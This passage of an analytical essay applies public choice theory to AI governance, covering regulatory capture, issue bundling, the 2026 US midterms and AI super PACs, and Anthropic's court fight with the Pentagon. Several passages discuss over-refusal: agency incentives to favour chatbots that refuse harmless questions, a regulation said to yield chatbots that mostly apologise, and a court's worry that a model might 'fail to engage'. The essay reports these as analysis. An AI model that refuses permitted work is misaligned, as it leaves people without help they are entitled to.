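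The counts cannot establish Public Citizen's conclusion that this surge "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". The 3,500 include a hospital chain's lobbyist who mentioned AI once, and Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* attributes only 30% of them to software and services companies. Congress might also have passed little on AI without any lobbying. The figures do fit Olson's account of who lobbies.

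### Officials who want a larger remit

William Niskanen, an economist and former Pentagon analyst, applied the same approach to civil servants in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). The head of an agency can't keep any profit, but his salary, staff and standing tend to grow with his budget. He also knows what the agency's work costs, while the legislators who pay for it mostly don't. So he can offer them a single package at a single price, and they will accept as long as the whole package seems worth the price.

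Suppose an agency audits AI models for $12 million each, and *Q* audits are worth 20*Q* − *Q*² million dollars to the public. Four audits are worth $64 million and cost $48 million, a surplus of $16 million. A fifth would add $11 million of value but cost $12 million, so the agency should stop at four. But eight audits are worth $96 million and cost the same, so legislators who can only accept or reject the agency's whole proposal have no reason to refuse it. In Niskanen's model the agency therefore does twice as many audits as it should and uses up the whole surplus.

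On this account, an agency that checks AI systems for forbidden content would keep finding new kinds of content to forbid. Its officials also have reason to prefer systems that refuse too much. The agency will face a hearing if a chatbot it approved helps someone make a weapon, but few people will complain to it if a chatbot refuses thousands of harmless questions.

Niskanen later conceded that officials care more about the part of the budget they can spend as they like than about its total size. Recent events fit his original model badly. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports that the current US administration has halted, dropped or withdrawn enforcement in hundreds of cases of alleged corporate wrongdoing. Politicians who want a regulator to do less can evidently get their way. Niskanen's original model is more plausible for the military, because politicians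 usually want it to be able to do more.

### Regulation as something an industry acquires

George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the line to explain why AI is prone to capture. Stigler treated regulation as a trade in which an organised industry can supply the money and votes politicians need, and the government can give the industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes and fix prices. The consumers who pay for this barely notice. Stigler found, for example, that American states in the early 1930s set looser weight limits for lorries where farmers owned more lorries and where railways had less to fear from road competition.

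Regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the public rules meant to govern it, doesn't require anyone to be corrupt. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited from the same bans. In R Street's version, people who sincerely fear AI are the Baptists, and large developers are the bootleggers, because compliance costs burden their smaller competitors more.

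The charge grew louder in September 2026, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the leading developers to slow down together and on Congress to require transparency and outside audits. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, replied that if the companies insisted on their own regulatory framework, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture." A partisan Townhall column, *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), agrees with him. Its best point is that Amodei asked for audits, which a large company can easily afford, but did not mention product liability, which would cost a company more the more harm it did. Research on other industries gives the suspicion some support. Klement's *Companies don't always oppose regulation* describes work by Luca Macedoni and Ariel Weinberger on American lobbying between 1999 and 2020. About two-thirds of the lobbying reports that took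 a clear position on a regulation supported it, and larger companies were more supportive than smaller ones.

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared the opposite, that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's recent efforts to avoid broad regulation with Sam Altman's support for it a few years earlier. Stigler's theory is consistent with both strict and lax rules, since an industry will seek whichever benefits it. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to say what the industry gained and what the public lost, because a rule that suits Anthropic may also be a good rule.

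In the same study, a former congressional staffer raised the clearest danger for AI values, suggesting that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law. A developer that already refuses certain requests would pay nothing to comply with a law requiring the same refusals, while its competitors would have to adopt them. The law would reflect the company's judgement about what an AI system should refuse, including any influence its commercial interests had on that judgement.

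Regulatory capture weakens the main reason for preferring the state. People who distrust a company's AI values because of its profit motive want a government to overrule the company. But if the company shapes the rule, its profit motive shapes the law, and customers can no longer escape it by switching to a competitor. The government also still has interests of its own. A ministry could relax a developer's safety duties while the developer made its model more useful to the police, and both would benefit.

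The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that capture has limits. A government captured by Anthropic would not have labeled the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI gained from its competitor's fall, but the Pentagon wanted models without restrictions for its own reasons. A government with a large stake of its own may be harder for companies to capture, but it is no less conflicted.

### How much capture have researchers found?

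Wei and colleagues conducted their 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They interviewed nobody then working for a company that developed general-purpose AI. They counted industry influence as capture only if it had produced a policy against the public interest, and they sorted 15 mechanisms of influence into five groups.

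| Type of influence | Mechanisms | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Advocacy; procedural obstruction | Lobbyists meet legislators at private dinners |
| Incentives | Donations, gifts and bribes; private threats; revolving door | A top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer became a Microsoft policy executive |
| Information | Agenda-setting; information management; information overload | OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
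| Culture | Group identity; relationship networks; status | Elected officials want to be close to a fashionable chief executive |
| Indirect influence | Capture of academics, private regulators and the media; public relations | University researchers depend on companies for computing power |

Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10 and information management in 9. These figures record what a small group of experts mentioned after the interviewer had shown them a list of mechanisms, not how often a mechanism changed a policy. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured at the time, although many were concerned about the industry's influence. They also named 14 different goals for AI regulation. People who disagree about what the public interest is will also disagree about whether an industry has captured policy, and people disagree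 about AI values more than about most things.

Two later studies have tried to count instances of capture. Birhane and colleagues drew up a longer list, of 27 mechanisms, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were attempts to shape how people think about AI and what they call "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious readings of existing law on subjects such as copyright and privacy. They urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but say they do not try to quantify how far it occurs. Their count depends on what journalists choose to report. Breaking copyright law also doesn't amount to capture unless the authorities let the company off because of its influence.

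*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests a narrower claim. American agencies must usually, by law, invite and consider public comments on the rules they propose, and some scholars fear that companies use this stage to bury regulators in technical material. The researchers used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Businesses were also not unusual in citing their own work. Just 38 commenters, from several types of organisation, made more than half of these self-citations.

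This is fairly good evidence that companies do not dominate citations in the written record, but weak evidence about their influence. A developer can tell an agency how its own model behaves without citing anything, and no university could check the claim. Tran and colleagues note that companies have large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. They also say they could not observe what effect the comments had, because many of the proposals have not led to a rule. Researchers have so far documented a great deal of industry effort to influence AI policy, but have not shown how much of the resulting policy it explains.

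### Does political competition correct the failures?

In *The Myth of Democratic Failure* (1995), Donald Wittman used economists' own reasoning about markets to dispute their claims of government failure. He argued that if economists expect a badly run company to lose business to a better one, they should expect a badly run government to lose votes to a better opposition. In his view, models of government failure usually assume that voters are very stupid, that politicians face little competition, or that political bargains are very hard to reach. He thought none of these assumptions was generally justified.

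Wittman argues that voters can follow a party, newspaper or pressure group they have found reliable, without reading contract clauses themselves. Their mistakes may also cancel out. If 900 of 1,000 voters know nothing and split evenly by chance, while the 100 informed voters prefer the better candidate by 70 to 30, she still wins by 520 to 480.

The arithmetic works only if the mistakes are random. If the 900 lean towards the worse candidate by just 480 to 420, he wins by 510 to 490. Voters' views on AI already differ by party, as polls on the Pentagon dispute showed, and people who take their opinions from the same source will make the same mistakes.

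Political competition also checks some of a government's interests better than others. An opposition party would be eager to reveal that a president had slanted the state's chatbots in his own favour. It has less to gain by exposing a defence ministry that wants an obedient model, because it hopes to run that ministry itself. So Wittman has a stronger answer to partisan distortion than to the institutional interests that all governing parties share.

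GSA's contract clause shows how hard it is to test these theories against each other. GSA narrowed its terms within months of the vendors' objections, without an election. Wittman could say that political bargaining had corrected a mistake with little effort, and Stigler that an industry had got the rules it wanted. Both may be right, since vendors who resisted the government's ideological terms were protecting their own business and, to some extent, citizens who did not want a president's politics in official chatbots.

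Evidence about voters' motives requires a larger change to the theory. In 1980 the psychologist David Sears and colleagues compared Americans' material interests with their opinions on unemployment, health insurance, crime and the busing of schoolchildren to desegregate schools. These interests had little effect on people's opinions, which depended much more on ideology, party and racial attitudes. Many later studies found much the same, with exceptions where the stakes were large and clear.

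Econlib's post shows how public choice theorists can accept this. Because a single vote almost never decides anything, a voter loses nothing by being generous and voting for what she thinks is right. An official's decisions take effect and have consequences for his career, so he has more reason to consider his own interests. On this view, the assumption of self-interest fits officials and lobbyists better than voters.

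Unselfish voters do not necessarily produce impartial AI values. A voter, like an honest minister, may sincerely think that a chatbot which agrees with her party is merely accurate, and so reward a government for the slant out of public spirit. She also loses nothing by being wrong, just as she loses nothing by voting generously, because her one vote is very unlikely to decide the election.

### Real governments and real companies

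In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised what he called the nirvana approach, in which a writer compares an existing institution with an ideal one and declares the existing one a failure because it falls short. He was responding to Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that private companies would spend too little on research because it was risky, and that the government or some other non-profit body should therefore pay for it. Demsetz replied that nobody could tell from examining companies alone whether a government would do better.

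Harold Demsetz named three fallacies. The "grass is greener" fallacy is assuming that the alternative is better, the "free lunch" fallacy is forgetting that an improvement has its own drawbacks, and the third is relying on people being different from how they are. Jiawei Zhang's *Nirvana AI Governance* finds all three in debates about AI. As an example of the first, it describes commentators who point to companies' profit motive and conclude that governments would control AI's risks better, without asking whether governments have the knowledge or the speed. Its example of the second is a Chinese regulation that forbade so many outputs that, in Zhang's view, developers would build chatbots that mostly apologise.

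Demsetz's warning applies equally to people who use public choice theory to defend companies. Econlib's post claims that government failures are "generally worse for most individuals" than market failures. Behavioural symmetry cannot establish that, because it is an assumption about motives, not about which institution restrains them better. R Street uses the risk of capture to argue for private governance, in which competing providers certify AI systems and lose business if their certificates prove worthless. It cites credit-rating agencies as a working example. But before the 2008 financial crisis, those agencies gave their highest ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed, and they were paid by the banks that issued them.

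Each of the four mechanisms has a counterpart in business. A pensioner with a hundred shares in a technology company has as little reason to study its AI policy as a voter does to study the government's. Customers who dislike a chatbot's slant are many and scattered, while an advertiser who benefits from it may be a single large client. Managers, like heads of agencies, may prefer a bigger organisation to a better one. Wei and colleagues include private auditors and standards bodies among the things an industry can capture.

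Zhang believes that market pressure will often make AI companies improve their systems without being told to, but he writes that self-regulation works best when users can see the improvement and it matches what the public expects. Customers soon notice if an assistant gets worse at writing code, but neither they nor voters are likely to notice that it has become slightly more favorable to one company or party until somebody tests it and publishes the results.

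## Do voters hold governments to account over AI?

Even if an auditor tests the government's AI systems and proves that officials slanted them, elections restrain officials only to the extent that people would vote differently because of the news. A voter who objects has only one vote, and she must also use it to express her views on prices, taxes, immigration and war.

### One vote for many issues

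Each vote for a candidate covers many issues at once, so a policy that almost every voter wants can still lose. Political scientists call this issue bundling. Imagine 100 voters, of whom 95 want limits on AI but vote on the economy, where 48 prefer candidate A and 47 prefer candidate B. The other five oppose limits and vote only on that issue. If A backs limits and B opposes them, B wins by 52 to 48. If B backs limits and A opposes them, A wins by 53 to 47. Either candidate would lose by backing limits alone, so both oppose them, and 95% of the voters don't get the limits they want.

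The example assumes that none of the 95 would base their vote on AI. If three of B's supporters would switch to a candidate who backed limits, A could win by 51 to 49 by backing limits. So a poll showing that most people want limits is a poor guide to what politicians will do. The number of people who would change their vote over AI matters more.

In *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators*, the economists Besley and Coate (2003) looked for the effects of bundling in American electricity regulation. In most states, politicians appoint the commissioners who regulate power companies. Few people choose a governor for his views on electricity prices, but the companies care a great deal about those prices, so a governor has reason to appoint commissioners the companies like. About ten states elect their commissioners instead. Candidates for commissioner have little to offer voters besides their position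 on regulation, so they have reason to side with consumers. Besley and Coate found that regulation favoured consumers more in states that elected their regulators.

Data from 49 states between 1970 and 1997 support the same conclusion. Electricity rates were significantly lower where voters elected regulators, and elected regulators were less likely to pass on changes in costs. States with access to cheaper ways of generating power were more likely to introduce elections. That alone would produce a gap in rates, but the gap remains after a statistical correction for it. In November 2025, two Democrats won seats on Georgia's Public Service Commission with more than 60% of the vote, although no Democrat had won a statewide state office there for nearly two decades. They had campaigned on rising power bills, and data centres were part of the argument.

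Americans do not elect an AI regulator. The president appoints the head of the General Services Administration, so a voter who dislikes the agency's contract clause for AI systems can only vote against the president's party. Electing a regulator would also cause problems, since a candidate might promise to ban whatever had most recently frightened voters.

### What voters reward and punish

Voters who care about AI still have to judge how well the government has handled it. Natural disasters are good for studying such judgements because a president doesn't cause a hurricane but does decide what to spend before and after it.

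*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) matched federal disaster spending to presidential election results in about 3,100 American counties from 1988 to 2004. Healy and Malhotra separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They compared each county with itself over time to account for its usual loyalties, and adjusted for the national result in each election so that a bad year for the president's party would not distort the estimates.

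Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points in a county, at a cost of roughly $27,000 for each extra vote. Spending on preparedness won no votes, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each $1 prevented more than $7 of damage in a single four-year election cycle. They put the total at about $15 after adding the savings in later cycles and allowing for interest and for defences wearing out. These are averages for the projects the government chose, so further projects would probably have saved less per dollar. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

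The president's party also appears to have steered relief spending, which voters rewarded, towards its own supporters. Counties received about 1.8% more relief for each extra percentage point of the vote they had given the party at the previous election, after allowing for the damage they had suffered.

Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why voters ignored preparedness. Confusion about which president to credit was probably not the main reason, because voters ignored projects even when they started and finished under one president. Voters responded only to relief paid directly to individuals, which people notice more easily than a flood that didn't happen.

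Surveys give a more favourable picture of voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* describes research by Sarah Anderson and colleagues, who found that legislators underestimate public support for preparation. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) reports a study by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino, which attributes opposition to preparedness spending more to poor information about its benefits than to inexperience with disasters. These findings are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's, because people may approve of preparation when an interviewer describes it but not know on election day whether the government did any.

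A government that prevents an AI disaster can therefore expect little credit for it. One that neglects safety may lose no support until something goes wrong, and by then its successor may be in office. Publicity about the benefits of prevention could improve these incentives, but a government has little reason to publicise precautions it didn't take.

Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels doubt that voters punish governments for the right things. Sharks killed four people in New Jersey in July 1916, and the state's beach resorts lost much of their summer trade. Achen and Bartels estimated that the attacks reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote in the beach counties by about three percentage points that November, although he could not have done anything about the sharks. They called this "blind retrospection".

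Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall challenged the finding in 2018. They collected data on every fatal shark attack in American history and county results for presidential elections from 1872 to 2012, and found little systematic evidence that attacks hurt the president's party. The New Jersey effect also became smaller and less certain when they analysed the same election in other reasonable ways. Achen and Bartels stand by their result. Healy and Malhotra's data provide little support for it, since the drop in the vote for the president's party after disaster damage in a county was too small to distinguish from zero.

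If Achen and Bartels are right, a government that prepared well for an AI accident could lose as many votes as one that prepared badly, so elections would give governments no reason to prepare. Voters are fairer than that if Fowler and Hall are right, but they still may not reward prevention. It is even harder for voters to punish a government for a slanted chatbot, because there may never be a visible failure.

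### What Americans said about AI in November 2026

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 tested on a large scale whether AI as an issue could move votes. In NBC's exit poll, reported by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than it would help. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor".

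Voters can call any number of issues a major factor, so the label is weaker evidence of an issue's importance than it sounds. In its wider exit poll, CBS News (2026) found that roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. CNN instead asked voters for their top concern. According to The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026), 39% chose the economy, 32% democracy and 14% immigration, with health care, foreign policy and crime making up the rest. Because those answers total 100%, CNN apparently didn't offer AI as a choice, so its poll can't show how many voters would have picked it.

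Even voters who care most about AI can hold a government to account over it only if the parties differ on it. In April 2026, Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported that 51% of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% thought Republicans would, a gap within the margin of error. Opinion on regulation was much less divided. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, cites a Gallup poll in which 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly.

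The exit polls also show a case of bundling. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, but they still voted mostly for Republican candidates. A Republican politician who welcomed data centres could annoy most of his supporters and lose few of them.

### AI money on both sides

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns, tried to influence what the new Congress would do about AI. Leading the Future wanted light federal regulation that would override state laws, while Public First wanted stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describe the networks' funders, and NDTV Profit counted their results within days of the vote.

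| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent funders | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own account |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future had a success rate of 85%, compared with 59% for Public First. But much of Leading the Future's success came from backing candidates who were going to win anyway. According to Stan, it spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

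The industry did worse in close races. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted 12 competitive races with a declared result by the morning after the election. The side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of them. Her figures mostly reflect cryptocurrency spending, which exceeded $64 million in the Ohio Senate race alone. Leading the Future's largest general-election spending was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost. Its network and a closely linked group spent $4.8 million on her, by Stan's count.

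Money may matter more in primaries, where fewer people vote and the candidates share a party label. White found in *Election results* that crypto and AI spenders got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, though again many of the winners would probably have won without help.

The most expensive fight over AI was the Democratic primary in June for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, came second. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the voters had not chosen an opponent of AI rules. It is unclear whether the attacks caused Bores's defeat, since more money was spent for him than against him, and Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg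 of bipartisan populist fury*, had written that he was nowhere near the front of the field when they began. Still, the result looks like the industry punishing a politician for regulating it, and other legislators may have taken it that way.

The victory also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI's employees objected, and that the network's only named Democratic funder later said he would not give again. The network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders opposed.

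Many of the advertisements avoided the subject their sponsors cared about. Associated Press' *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026) describes how AI and crypto groups in the Illinois Democratic primaries promised to fight President Trump and only occasionally alluded to their own industries. One of Leading the Future's first advertisements, in a Texas Republican primary, praised a "Trump conservative" and didn't mention AI directly, as Gold reports. These groups exploited bundling by choosing candidates for their AI policy and promoting them to voters on other grounds. Voters persuaded by such advertisements aren't holding anyone to account over AI.

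Voters who wanted AI companies to have less influence could not simply follow Public First's endorsements, because the group also depended on an AI company. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that half of the $80 million raised by its affiliate, Public First Action, came from Anthropic. Sledge adds that Anthropic barred the use of its donations for elections, but money that pays for a group's other work can free other donors' money for campaigns. In Illinois, super PACs from both camps opposed progressives who wanted heavier regulation, according to the Associated Press. Public First's policies may still be better for the public, but when both camps rely on people with a stake in AI, they are likely to neglect candidates whose policies would cost the whole industry money.

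Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, also spent more than $1 million against candidates it considered too close to the industry, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. It had far less to spend than either network.

### AI or the national swing?

Democrats won control of Congress, which *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes partly to opposition to data centres. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) lists Democrats who won after campaigning against data centres or technology companies, including Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas. Annie Andrews beat an opponent she called "Data Center Darline" in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

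These candidates had much else in their favour. Only 38% of voters in the early CBS News exit poll approved of Trump, and about six in ten said he was a factor in their vote for the House. Republicans also lost Senate races in Iowa and Kansas, where AI groups had spent less than $200,000 each, by White's count. A Democrat who attacked data centres might have won without doing so.

The losses of Republicans backed by AI money are better evidence. Stan cites a *Fortune* tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. If voters had mainly been punishing politicians for opposing AI rules, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done noticeably better than those backed by Leading the Future. The number of races is small, but the pattern fits a vote against the president's party better than a vote on AI. To isolate any effect of AI, researchers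 would need to compare Democrats who campaigned on it with Democrats in similar districts who did not, but the first analyses after the election mostly counted winners and losers.

Local ballot measures avoid this problem because people vote on one question at a time. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 such measures, according to Stan, while NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted for restrictions. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) objects that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only required approval or changed zoning rules. Even so, people with a separate vote on data centres used it very differently from people choosing between two parties, as Besley and Coate's theory predicts.

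But voters can oppose data centres without having any opinion about what a chatbot should refuse to do. CBS polling earlier in 2026 linked this opposition to worries about the environment and local resources. Fear of losing a job to AI is also different from concern about AI values, because an impartial AI system could still put an accountant out of work, and a government could slant the system without affecting her job.

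Voters were also mostly angry at companies, and many wanted the government to do more. That gives politicians a reason to regulate AI, but not a reason to keep their own interests out of the rules. A president could satisfy much of this demand by taking control of AI values himself. If he then made the systems more favorable to his party, voters who had asked for tougher rules might think he had done what they wanted.

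Voters may be more willing to punish a government for slanting a chatbot if the slant fits a broader complaint. About six in ten voters in the CBS exit poll thought Trump put his own interests ahead of the country's. An opposition party could present a slanted chatbot as another example of this, which might lose the government votes that the slant alone would not. Bundling issues together can therefore hurt a government too, but mainly when many voters already distrust it.

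Elections can also restrain politicians who misjudge why people voted. An official may expect heavy punishment from voters if he believes that colleagues lost their seats over AI. NDTV Profit quotes Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden who now works for a progressive advocacy group, as saying that members of Congress would fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money. Jacquez has reason to encourage that fear, but if enough members share it, it will influence them whether or not it is justified. It would do more to deter them from siding openly with AI companies than from slanting a model that the government buys.

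### When the government's own system does the harm

Two scandals outside the United States are closer to the problem of a self-serving government, because in both the state itself used an automated system against its citizens. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and many had to repay sums they could not afford. The authority's risk-scoring algorithm counted foreign nationality as a risk factor for fraud. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and Mark Rutte's government resigned the next month.

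Dutch voters knew all this when they voted in March 2021. Rutte's party gained a seat, and the four governing parties together rose from 76 seats to 78. The Socialist Party, whose MP Renske Leijten had helped expose the scandal, fell from 14 seats to 9. The scandal had brought down the government, but the pandemic dominated the campaign and most voters chose on other grounds. Some may have felt that the government's resignation was punishment enough.

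Australia's "Robodebt" scheme also survived an election. From 2016 the government used automated comparisons of tax and welfare records to demand repayment of debts that many people did not owe. Newspapers covered the complaints heavily from early 2017, but voters re-elected the government in May 2019. They voted it out in 2022, more than two years after a Federal Court case had led it to abandon the method.

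## Do courts and legislatures restrain a government that wants to control AI's limits?

Robodebt survived an election but ended after a court case. Judges can act between elections and rule on one government decision at a time. But they can enforce only the law that legislatures have made, and they are most reluctant to overrule a government on war and national security, where its stake in AI values is greatest. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed both weaknesses in 2026.

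### From a contract clause to a blacklist

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history behind one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons had applied to the Pentagon throughout, and the Pentagon had seen no security risk in them. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and a large contract in July 2025.

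That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons that fire without a human decision, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

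Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he might label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

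On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

Hegseth signed the formal determinations afterwards, on 3 March, under two different statutes. He relied on a four-page risk memorandum by an under secretary, Emil Michael. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

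Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because one of the statutes requires all challenges to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and one of the designations on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while the case was pending, but agreed to hear the case quickly.

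Litigation also made the government retreat. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the Justice Department told Lin's court the orders would not stop defence contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. By August the government had conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic.

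### "Subvert" and "manipulate"

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao in the majority and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The two statutes define a supply chain risk in different words.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
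| Enacted | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Does it require a bad motive? | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to the D.C. Circuit majority |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

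Lin read the older statute as a defence against hidden attacks. She reasoned that a company stating its limits openly in a negotiation is not a saboteur, even if it is stubborn. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic had no bad motive and had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion. But the majority held that the newer statute covers what a supplier does, whatever its reasons. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so in the majority's view it manipulates how Claude works.

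The majority's best argument is that Congress had the older definition available in 2018 and chose broader words. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Henderson answers that the final words of a list take their meaning from the words before them. A rule against "punching, kicking or otherwise touching" an opponent would not normally forbid a handshake. On her reading, "otherwise manipulate" covers deceptive or hostile acts like sabotage, which comes earlier in the list. The law professor Kevin Frazier agrees with her. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), he objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

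Under the majority's reading, every leading AI developer, not just Anthropic, "manipulates" its product, because each trains its models to refuse some requests. According to a National Law Review article, the ruling could even reach a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. The Pentagon must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over checking Claude's uses system by system, so these requirements may not restrain him much.

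### The same emails, two conclusions

Both courts also had to decide whether the government had violated the Constitution, so the wording of the statutes cannot explain their whole disagreement. Anthropic claimed that officials had punished it for criticising them. To win such a claim, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

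Lin found that the government could not prove this. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without complaint, and nobody in the government had mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument reached the newspapers. In his memorandum, Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever contract it signed. Lin reasoned that if that were true, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have protected the company, so its refusal could not be the full explanation.

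The D.C. Circuit majority thought the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company had refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it. The Pentagon kept trying to do business with the company even after Amodei published his views, and excluded it only after the refusal.

Both courts relied on the Pentagon's continued negotiations. Lin took them as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage, and the majority took them as evidence that officials were not punishing speech. Both inferences could be correct, because officials may have used the designation mainly as leverage, to make a supplier accept their terms and to show other suppliers the consequences of refusing. The government would then be using a security power to remove limits on its own conduct, which is close to the conflict of interest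 at issue here. Under the majority's reading of the 2018 statute, this motive would not make the designation unlawful as long as the Pentagon reasonably saw a risk.

The courts also disagreed about how much control Anthropic had over Claude. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. Lin found that Anthropic's two limits on the Pentagon existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Once a model was running on the Pentagon's systems, the company could not see it, change it or switch it off, and any new version had to pass the Pentagon's tests first.

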